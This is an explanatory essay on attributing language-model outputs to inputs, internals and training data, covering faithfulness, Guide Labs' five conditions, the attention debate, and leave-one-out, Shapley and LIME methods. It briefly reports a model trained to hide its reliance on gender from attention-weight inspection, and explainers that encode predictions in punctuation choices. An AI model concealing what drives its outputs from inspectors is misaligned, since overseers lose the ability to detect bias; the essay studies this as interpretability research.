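# Attribution for frozen language models and for models trained to be explained

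## What is an attribution, and when is it faithful?

An attribution scores how much each part of the input, each internal feature or each training text contributed to a machine-learning model's output. People use attributions to find out why a language model gave an answer, to look for hidden biases and to trace errors to their origin. Most attributions are post hoc, which means that people compute them on a finished model that wasn't designed to support them. Others are built in, which means that the developers chose the model's training or architecture to support them. Both kinds can be wrong, and a reader usually cannot tell from the scores alone.

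### Tokens and logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, which summarises the token and its context. For every token $y$ in its vocabulary, the model multiplies $h$ with a stored list of numbers, $W_y$, to get a raw score called a logit, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, so that a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. In next-token prediction, the model uses the text so far to produce these probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that really came next. Attributions often explain a single logit, because it is one number and is computed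 close to the output.

### Input, internals and training data

Three research communities have worked on attribution, each with its own vocabulary. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that they share one problem. Each looks for a function that assigns scores for a given output, but one community scores parts of the input, another the model's components, and the third the training data. They also share techniques, which are to remove or alter parts and measure the effect, to fit a simple linear model to the results, or to compute gradients (how fast the output changes with a tiny change elsewhere).

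The input is the text that the model receives. Suppose that a model screens résumés, and the scores show that the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" mattered for its recommendation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, use this case to show that an explanation can reveal a possible bias even if nobody has recorded the applicants' gender. One way to get such a score is ablation: replace the token with a baseline, a blank that stands for "nothing here", and run the model again. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical paper from the company Guide Labs, define the score of token $i$ as

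$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the full text and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the text with that token blanked out. If the logit for "reject" is 6 with the word "Woman" and 2 without it, the word scores 4.

The internals are what the model computes between input and output. Researchers score neurons, whole layers or concepts, a concept being an internal variable together with a description that people can read. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, show a chatbot answering a question about the fauna of Africa, next to a panel that lists "Wildlife" among the concepts behind the answer. In a model whose last step adds up the contributions of its concepts, the logit splits into

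$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. A logit of 10 for "lion" might consist of 5 from "wildlife", 3 from "Africa" and a residual of 2.

A reader may suspect that a chatbot's paragraph on lions comes from a particular encyclopedia article. Attribution to training data can address two easily confused questions about that article. The causal question is whether the output would have been different if the model had never trained on the article. The direct way to find out is to remove the article, retrain the model and compare the outputs, which takes a great deal of compute for a large model. The similarity question is whether the article resembles the output, judged by the model's internal representations of the two texts. Madsen and colleagues answer the similarity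 question and explicitly do not claim to answer the causal one. The answers can differ because, if a hundred articles contain the same facts about lions, removing the closest match may change nothing.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that other researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation matches the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have one quality without the other. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 methods for natural-language processing (NLP), give an extreme example of each case. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation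 that listed the words people say they would rely on themselves would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also look odd and still be faithful. Suppose an attribution method gives high scores to "the" and "a" in a film-review classifier's input, and a low score to "awesome". The scores may be wrong, or the classifier may depend on "the" and "a" because of an accident in its training data.

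An attribution that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has no connection to how the model reached its answer.

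Faithfulness matters because people act on explanations they believe. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Without an explanation, the judge knows that the grounds for the prediction are unknown and can discount it accordingly. A convincing but false explanation removes that caution, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar problem in an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues on attention weights. In many models, these weights govern how much information flows from each token, and people often read them as an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still relying on gender for its predictions. Anyone who checked the attention weights would have concluded that the model was free of gender bias and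 safe to use.

The harm is smaller where people treat the explanation as a guess and check it some other way. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* mentions drug discovery, where laboratory experiments verify the hypotheses that an explanation suggests.

Lyu and colleagues found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run, and the tests often give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg objected to treating it as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They asked for a graded measure that would let people judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

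### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues propose a measurable definition, in which an attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. They would call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet these two conditions and three others, nativeness, interpretation and coverage.

The people proposing these conditions have a commercial interest in a definition that their own model meets and that ordinary models mostly fail. Guide Labs describes itself as a "product-focused research company", and its home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, lists Y Combinator among its investors. Its chatbot platform, Clarity, runs on Steerling-8B, the model that the paper presents, and Plant and Guo invite other companies to become partners. The company also promises more in some places than in others. In *Interpretable Intelligence*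 (2024, revised March 2026), its chief executive, Adebayo, calls Steerling-8B "fully transparent by design" and writes that one can trace which training documents "drove" an output. The paper claims only resemblance for training documents, and Guide Labs' web summary of it, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model". Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as a post hoc method.

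I

n what follows, the five conditions therefore serve as a checklist and not as a settled standard.

| Condition | Requirement | An example of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. | Somebody fits a small formula to a loan model's decisions and reports its weight for "debt", but the loan model computes no such quantity. |
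| Agreement | The scores predict the measured effect of an intervention, within a tolerance. | The scores imply that blanking out "not" lowers a logit by 0.5, and it falls by 4. |
| Validity | The intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered. | The blank is a symbol that the model never met in training. |
| Interpretation | The human label describes the variable correctly. | A variable with the label "sports" also carries information about gender. |
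| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a set share of the output, and the explainer reports the rest. | The required share is half, but the named concepts supply 5% of a logit and the residual 95%. |

Nativeness distinguishes what a model contains from what it uses. Lyu and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues, who found that language models encode the tense and number of words even when neither matters for the task. A separate classifier could read the tense off the hidden state with high accuracy and still explain nothing about the output. Matching the model's outputs is also not enough to make an explanation faithful. Lyu and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs, which can return the same list every time but get there by different steps.

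Agreement is the condition with a formula. The explainer intervenes on the model, for instance by blanking out a token or changing a concept variable, and measures how far the logit moves. Call this observed change $\Delta \ell_y$. The scores alone, without a run of the altered model, imply a predicted change $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$. Agreement holds if

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi,$$

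where $\xi$ is the tolerance. In the table's example the gap is 3.5, so the attribution fails at any tolerance below that. The choice of $\xi$ carries a lot of weight. If no intervention under study moves the logit by more than 2, then a tolerance of 2 would pass an attribution that gives every token a score of zero.

The choice of interventions matters as much. If a score is the measured effect of blanking out one token, repeating that intervention can't test it. Blanking out several tokens together is a real test. If a prompt mentions Paris twice, blanking out either mention alone may change nothing, because the other remains. Both mentions then score zero, and their sum predicts that blanking out both will change nothing, though the logit may drop sharply. Zhang and colleagues say that missing such interactions is a general weakness of methods that remove one thing at a time.

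Validity is whether the measurement means anything. If a model was not trained on text with blanks, its response to one may reflect how it handles unfamiliar input more than what the missing word contributed. An attribution could predict that response perfectly, and so meet the agreement condition, without explaining how the model handles normal text. For blanked-out tokens, Madsen and colleagues require that the model was trained on text with such blanks. For concepts, they require that edits stay within the variable's normal range or use values sampled for it. It is debatable whether a condition about training is fair to apply to a frozen model, whose weights the explainer cannot or may not change.

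Interpretation and coverage concern what a human reader learns from an explanation. In the "sports" example, the number can correctly predict how the logit moves when the variable changes, but the label misleads because a reader who sees "sports" has no reason to suspect that gender plays a part. Coverage matters because an explanation can be correct and still explain very little. The concept contributions and the residual add up exactly to the logit even when every concept contributes almost nothing, so an exact sum doesn't show that the concepts matter.

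The checklist fits some of the three targets better than others. Interpretation applies mostly to concepts, since a word in the prompt needs no label. A search for similar training texts involves no intervention, so there is no predicted change to compare with an observed one. For that search, Madsen and colleagues ask only that the similarity scores come from the representation the model uses to make its predictions.

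## When is a model frozen, and when is it built to be explained?

How far an explainer can meet or check the five conditions depends on whether the explainer may change the model's weights and on what the explainer can read. The phrase "black box" tends to obscure the difference between the two. For example, an auditor who cannot change a bank's model may still be able to read all its weights, while a customer of a closed model may be able to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) without seeing its weights.

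### Weight control and access

The table sorts explainers by both questions. Each row adds to the access in the rows above it.

| What the explainer can read | No change to the weights | Fine-tuning only | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-5 with reasoning on, through OpenAI's interface | o4-mini, for customers who already fine-tune | No practical case |
| Token probabilities | GPT-5.1 with reasoning off | GPT-4.1, for customers who already fine-tune | No practical case |
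| Activations and gradients | OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss, for an auditor of a company that uses it | gpt-oss, for a developer who adapts it | A keyboard model that learns on people's phones, so that its developer never sees the text |
| Training data | OLMo, a fully published model from the Allen Institute for AI, for an auditor | OLMo, for a developer who adapts it | Steerling-8B, for Guide Labs |

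Two cells have no practical case because anyone who trains a model from scratch holds its weights, and so can read its activations too.

Whether a model is frozen depends on who is using it. Steerling-8B is not frozen for Guide Labs, which trained it, but it is frozen for someone who uses it through the chatbot platform Clarity. Whether developers built a model to be explained is a fact about its history, so it is the same for everyone. A model can therefore be both frozen and built to be explained.

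Fine-tuning is becoming less available for closed models. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, since July an organisation has also needed to have run a fine-tuned model within the past 60 days to create a new fine-tuning job, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to create one. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The choice of models was already narrow. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user reports that only GPT-4.1 variants could be fine-tuned on example answers, and only o4-mini could be fine-tuned by reward.

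Access to token probabilities is patchy too. According to a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model has returned them since o1-preview, and another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message developers get when they request them. The user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* got them from GPT-5.1, but only with reasoning switched off and without a fixed output format. A working request in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows that the older GPT-4.1 nano returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position. These are users' reports, and the behaviour may change without notice. Access can also depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin could not get probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's interface for software written for OpenAI's models, but this does not show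 whether Google's own interface provides them.

Token probabilities matter because they allow an explainer to recover part of what the logits contain. The logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. The shared term cancels when the explainer subtracts one token from another:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = \ell_a - \ell_b.$$

An explainer can measure exactly how blanking out a word changes the gap between "reject" and "accept", but cannot tell whether "reject" fell or "accept" rose. If a token drops out of the top 20, the explainer learns only an upper limit on its probability. If the model returns only text, the explainer has to run the prompt many times and count the answers. With a hundred runs, the estimate of a share near one half would be accurate only to within about ten percentage points.

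Closed interfaces can also interfere with ablation. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops the model's stored reasoning when a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation, and warns that answers can get worse. If an explainer deletes one word from an earlier message and the answer changes, the cause may be the missing word or the missing reasoning.

### The intrinsic and post hoc positions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where a decision deeply affects someone's life, developers should build models that people can follow directly instead of explaining black boxes. By "black box" she means either a model too complicated for anyone to understand or one that a company keeps secret. Her main example, COMPAS, is a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It is secret but, judging by its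 documentation, not complicated. A large language model is too complicated to understand even if anyone can download its weights, so white-box access wouldn't remove her objection.

Rudin's best-known argument is that explanations must be wrong. By an explanation she means a surrogate model, which imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, people could use the surrogate instead of the original. Since it isn't, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere, and one that matches the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account in one case out of ten. The argument works well against surrogates, but it has less force against an attribution that reports a measurement, such as "blanking out this word lowered the logit by 4", which can be exactly true without replacing the model.

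Such a statement leaves out nearly everything about the model, and Rudin has a separate argument about incomplete explanations. She shows two heat maps of one photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marking the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which part of the photograph the network used but not how the network used it.

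Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her claim is mainly about data like these, which people can organise into meaningful features such as a defendant's age. Generating text takes far more than three rules, so researchers have to test the claim separately for language models. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The result is respectable, but the comparison is the company's own, and the difference in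 compute makes it hard to isolate how much the interpretable design lowers performance.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to show that no such model exists. According to the review, this would probably rule out black boxes for nearly all such decisions.

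Madsen and colleagues, in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe Rudin's view as one of two opposed paradigms. Researchers in her camp, the intrinsic paradigm, believe that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. Those in the post hoc paradigm believe that people can explain black boxes too, although it may be very hard, and that black boxes will suit a wider range of tasks. Madsen and colleagues find few successes in either paradigm. Intrinsic designs usually constrain only part of a network and leave the rest opaque. Post hoc researchers keep proposing methods that others later debunk, and without a guarantee nobody could be sure of recognising a faithful one.

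Most users work with frozen models, whichever side is right. Companies tend to choose an existing general-purpose model and think about explanations later. Insurers and lenders use post hoc methods even for high-stakes decisions because they usually lack the staff to build a competitive interpretable model. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do so. Fine-tuning has also become less attractive. Tessl, a software company, quotes an OpenAI email telling developers that prompting is now cheaper and faster.

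Some questions can only be answered by explaining a frozen model. An applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her last month needs an explanation of that model, not of a better-designed successor. The time to get one may also be limited. OpenAI, for example, publishes shutdown dates for older versions of its models and names a substitute for each. If one of those versions rejected her, outsiders can no longer test it after its shutdown date.

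### Two ways to draw the line

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The alternative is to classify a model by whether explanation was one of the aims of its training or design.

The path criterion depends heavily on what "interpretable" means, since the ordinary neurons of an ordinary model are also on the path to its output. The survey lists two designs as intrinsic that are widespread in models nobody would call transparent. In gated layers (GLU and SwiGLU), one part of a layer turns another part's output up or down. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Gao and colleagues themselves write that standard mixture-of-experts designs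 mainly serve to make models larger, and that developers usually tune the routers to spread the load. The history test is more useful here because it separates these designs from variants whose developers wanted each expert to have a recognisable job.

The path criterion also sets no minimum for how much of the output must pass through the interpretable parts. Some models predict through a layer of named concepts but keep a side channel for information the concepts miss. Gao and colleagues count these as intrinsic designs that trade some fidelity for capability. Such a model can meet the path criterion and still fail the coverage condition.

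A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features and then rebuilds the activations from the list. When researchers fit one to a fixed model, the model runs as before and no later layer uses the features. The features are off the path, and Gao and colleagues accordingly call the method post hoc. Researchers can put the features on the path by feeding the rebuilt activations back into the model, but these differ slightly from the real ones, so the path belongs to an altered model. The method is also post hoc on the history test, if the test is applied to the model's history and not the autoencoder's. In CoCoMix, by contrast, developers use a sparse autoencoder during pretraining. They train the language model to predict concept features and mix the predictions into its hidden states, so features of the same kind become part of the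 model on both tests.

A system can pass both tests and still give unfaithful explanations, so neither test can replace the five conditions. Suppose that developers train two networks together. The explainer picks a few words from a film review, and the predictor sees only those words and decides whether the review is positive. The system passes both tests because the chosen words are on the path and explanation was an aim of the training. Yet *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* cites a finding by Jethani and colleagues that such explainers often learn to encode the prediction in their choice. The explainer could work out the verdict, then pick a comma for "positive" and a full stop for "negative". The predictor would get the right answer from the punctuation, but a user who saw a highlighted comma would learn nothing about how the explainer judged the review. Jethani and colleagues'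 remedy is to train the two networks separately, but even then the explainer may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The last case is a fine-tuned copy of a frozen model. A developer can copy the model's weights and adapt the copy, for instance by masked fine-tuning, which teaches it to handle blanks, or by B-cos conversion, which changes its layers so that their calculations are easier to summarise. The copy counts as built to be explained because explanation was an aim of its training, but the original model is unchanged.

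### What a copy can explain about the original

An attribution describes how one particular set of weights responds to changes. A copy has other weights, so its attribution is at first only about the copy. How far it applies to the original depends on how similarly the two respond, and there is a simple bound. Suppose that an intervention moves the original's logit by $\Delta$ and the copy's by $\Delta'$, while the copy's attribution predicts a change of $\hat{\Delta}'$. Then

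$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}'| \le |\Delta - \Delta'| + |\Delta' - \hat{\Delta}'| \le \delta + \xi,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the two models' responses and $\xi$ is the tolerance that the attribution meets on the copy. If the scores predict the copy's responses to within 0.3, and the two models' responses differ by up to 0.5, the scores could be wrong about the original by up to 0.8. An explainer who hasn't measured $\delta$ can make no claim about the original. Measuring it on a sample supports a claim only about similar texts and interventions.

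Similar predictions on ordinary inputs do not make $\delta$ small. In Rudin's account of COMPAS, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to its scores, found that the surrogate depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it. Rudin argues that the surrogate could not show whether COMPAS depends on race, and she does not claim to know what COMPAS computes. The Guide Labs paper by Madsen and colleagues cites work in which models with indistinguishable accuracy gave contradictory attributions for the same input.

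The bound applies only to outputs. Claims about internal features need further evidence, because two models could give similar responses but compute them differently. Gao and colleagues describe one attempt to link the internal features of two models, in which researchers train a sparse, readable model jointly with a dense one and learn linear maps between their hidden states. With these maps, they can use the sparse model's features to annotate the dense model, but they still have to measure how well each annotation fits.

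The rule also covers successive versions of a product. When OpenAI replaces an old version with a new one, customers can apply an explanation computed on the old version to the new one only as far as someone has compared the two.

### Attention weights as a test case

Attention weights seem like a natural explanation because they are part of the computation. In the older models at the centre of this debate, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. The attention mechanism gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted average

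$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

Attention weights meet the path criterion because changing them changes the average. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested them on ten datasets, including film reviews, hospital notes and question answering.

They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures, gradients and the effect of leaving a word out. They used a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across datasets and classes, attention's average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leaving words out. Gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other considerably better on nearly every dataset.

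Jain and Wallace then held the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each text, and often found little change in the output even where the model had put a large weight on one word. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly the same, to within 0.01 for text classification. In one negative film review, the model had given a high weight to "waste", but weights that stressed "was" produced the same, strongly negative prediction. The exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words were decisive for patients whom the model judged diabetic, and moving attention away from those words changed the output. Jain and Wallace concluded that it is misleading to show people a heat map of attention and imply that the highlighted words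 were responsible for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. The model had learnt its attention mechanism together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights separately from those layers. They also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and many weightings of 179 numbers add up to the same verdict. Finding a second set of weights doesn't show that the first is false, since attention could offer one explanation among several.

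In the first of their four tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the models. On two news datasets the models did almost as well as with learned attention, so the learned weights could hardly be a good explanation there. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Next, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies from the starting point alone. It varied little for short film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients seem less remarkable.

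They also trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's. Unlike the earlier search, the adversary had to use one set of parameters for all texts. Finally, they gave various attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, to test whether the weights identify useful words. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of network as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The adversaries are the strongly divergent ones that Wiegreffe and Pinter used for the last test.

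| Task | Full model, learned attention | Full model, equal weights | Full model, adversary | Simple network, learned attention | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
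| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |

On long film reviews, the adversary matched the original model's accuracy with very different attention weights. With a milder setting, Wiegreffe and Pinter found such a model for each of the four tasks. They conceded that this is a reason for caution if one looks to attention for the one true explanation. But the adversary's weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, and worse than equal weights on film reviews. They took this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

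Both results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they appear. The adversary is another model, so by the rule about copies its attention is not direct evidence about the original's. The adversary does show that a user cannot infer a model's attention from its predictions. The simple network tests whether the weights point to words useful for the task, but a model could give high weights to useful words and still depend on something else.

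Jain and Wallace's own comparison gives the best clue to what went wrong. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. In the recurrent network, the hidden state at "waste" can also contain information about the surrounding words. The attention weight correctly applies to that hidden state, but a heat map presents it as applying to the word. The path criterion did not reveal this problem because it concerns the variables that the model computes, and people had mislabeled those variables.

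The history test fits better. These models had attention mainly because it improved their predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* led other researchers to try to make attention explain better, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of these attempts, including guided training, sparser weights and training objectives for individual words.

The debate continued over transformers, which stack many layers of attention and underlie today's language models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, call the formal arguments against attention incorrect. They isolate what they call the effective part of the attention weights and report that it has a causal role in predictions on tasks that need context. Their result concerns a processed version of attention,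 so it would not show that a heat map of the raw weights explains a prediction.

### Can a frozen model meet the validity condition?

Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the detached weights on grounds of validity, because Jain and Wallace had put the model in states that its training never produced. The Guide Labs paper by Madsen and colleagues defines validity by training, so a frozen model fails the definition whenever its training did not include the explainer's blank, however sensibly the model responds. Madsen and colleagues also grant that post hoc methods "can in principle succeed", but for methods that rely on a blank the model never saw in training, their definition rules out success before anyone has measured anything.

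Some attributions can still be used on a frozen model. RoBERTa, an older language model, was trained to fill in masked words because that is a good way to learn language, so its training included sentences with blanks even though explanation wasn't the purpose. An explainer can also replace a word with another that keeps the sentence ordinary, since any language model has trained on ordinary sentences.

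The definition is hard to apply to closed models because outsiders rarely know what the training covered. Training is also only indirect evidence of how a model behaves. For example, a model trained on text with one word in seven blanked out may still respond strangely when an explainer blanks out nine in ten.

A version that measurement could satisfy would be about behaviour. The explainer takes a sample of texts and changes one position at a time in two ways. Inserting the blank moves the logit by $\Delta_{\text{blank}}$. Inserting several ordinary words that fit the sentence moves it by $\bar{\Delta}_{\text{words}}$ on average. The blank would count as valid for texts of this kind if

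$$|\Delta_{\text{blank}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{words}}| \le \eta$$

at a stated share of positions, say 95%, for a tolerance $\eta$ that the explainer fixes in advance. If blanking out "not" lowers a logit by 4, and ordinary replacements such as "really" and "also" lower it by 3.8 on average, the blank is a fair substitute. If they lower it by only 1, most of the effect probably comes from the strangeness of the blank.

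One weakness of this version is that it assumes an average over ordinary words is a reasonable meaning of "absent", and somebody has to choose the words. Passing on one sample also gives no assurance about very different texts, or about blanking out many words at once. Training on many patterns of blanks, by contrast, gives some reason to expect sensible behaviour across all of them. A developer who trained on blanks could still run the measurement to check that the training worked. The test doesn't require access to weights or training data. An explainer who has token probabilities can run it on the gap between two logits, so customers of some closed models could do so today.

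## How is a frozen model's output attributed to its input?

Once an explainer has a blank that the model handles sensibly, the next step is to turn measurements into scores, and different methods can turn the same measurements into very different scores. Take a frozen model that classifies film reviews. Its sentiment logit is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", which an explainer can work out from token probabilities. Suppose that a review contains the phrase "not bad", and that blanking out one or both words gives these results:

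| Words left in the review | Sentiment logit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

These four numbers fully describe how the two words affect the logit. An attribution has to compress them into two scores, one for each word, which always loses some information.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out applies the ablation from the résumé example to each part of the input in turn. Without "not", the logit falls from 1 to −2, so "not" scores 3. Without "bad", it falls from 1 to −1, so "bad" scores 2. The method needs one run of the model for the full text and one for each part, or 99 runs for a prompt of 98 sentences. Each score exactly measures the effect of one deletion, but the scores add up to 5, while the two words together raise the logit by only 1.

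The mismatch comes from an interaction between the words. Let $z_n$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is blank, and let $z_b$ do the same for "bad". Then

$$\ell = -z_n - 2z_b + 4z_n z_b$$

reproduces all four results. Each word lowers the logit on its own, and the combination adds 4. Leave-one-out credits the whole 4 to "not" and again to "bad", so it counts the interaction twice.

Shapley values divide the interaction instead. They come from game theory, where they serve to share out a team's winnings among its members. The explainer starts with an empty text, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each word changes the logit when it arrives. If "not" comes first, it contributes −1, and "bad" then contributes 2. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −2, and "not" then contributes 3. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is 1 for "not" and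 0 for "bad". For $d$ parts, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts and $v(S)$ is the logit when only the parts in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. Shapley values always add up to the total change, here 1, and Shapley proved that no other rule combines this property with a few other reasonable ones.

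The zero for "bad" means that the word raises the logit in one order by as much as it lowers it in the other. A user could easily misread the zero as "no effect" and predict a change of 0 from deleting "bad". The observed change is −2, so that reading fails the agreement test at any tolerance below 2. A user who wants to know the effect of deleting "bad" needs the leave-one-out score.

Reporting the interaction separately would avoid the problem for two words, since −1, −2 and +4 predict every case. This becomes impractical for long prompts, because 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

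Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for long prompts, because they need a run for every combination of parts, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$ runs for 98 sentences. Explainers can sample some of the orders or restrict the combinations. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a local version that varies only a part and its neighbours and leaves the rest of the text in place. With one neighbour on each side, there are eight combinations per part, so 98 sentences need at most 784 runs. Applied to words, this version would detect the interaction in "not bad" but miss one between "not" and a word further along. The method also reduces the number of runs by scoring whole sentences first, then splitting only the important ones into phrases or words.

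### Linear surrogates

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, blanks out random combinations of parts, records the output each time, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula is a surrogate model, and its coefficients are the scores. If all four versions of "not bad" count equally, the best-fitting formula is

$$\hat{\ell} = -1 + 1 \cdot z_n + 0 \cdot z_b.$$

The scores are 1 and 0, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods generally differ when there are more than two words. The formula is off by 1 in all four cases and accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the logit. An explainer who checks the fit can therefore see that the scores leave out something important, which they couldn't see from the Shapley values alone.

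LIME usually gives more weight to versions that are close to the original text, and the weights can change the scores. If the version with both words blank gets almost no weight, the formula can fit the other three versions nearly perfectly, and the scores become 3 and 2, as in leave-one-out. Two people using LIME with different weights could therefore disagree about whether "bad" matters without either making a mistake.

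Rudin's objection to surrogates applies less strongly to LIME, because its surrogate approximates the model only on variations of a single text, and the explainer can measure how accurate the approximation is.

LIME's standard settings require thousands of model runs per text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cut this to a fixed number of runs per part of the text, such as ten, and blank out only a few parts at once. They tested their version by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how fast the log-probability of the model's output fell, where a larger number means a faster fall. For a small summarisation model on BBC articles, the figures were 14.7 for their version, 14.1 for leave-one-out (deleting one part at a time), and 10.7 for the default Shapley method for text in a popular software library. For a second model, on question answering, they were 61.2, 59.9 and 59.4. Their version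 was only slightly better than leave-one-out on these two models.

### Whole answers and ContextCite

A classifier's answer is a single token, but a chatbot's answer may have hundreds. The usual target is then the log-probability of the whole answer $R$, which is the sum over its tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$:

$$\log p(R \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}).$$

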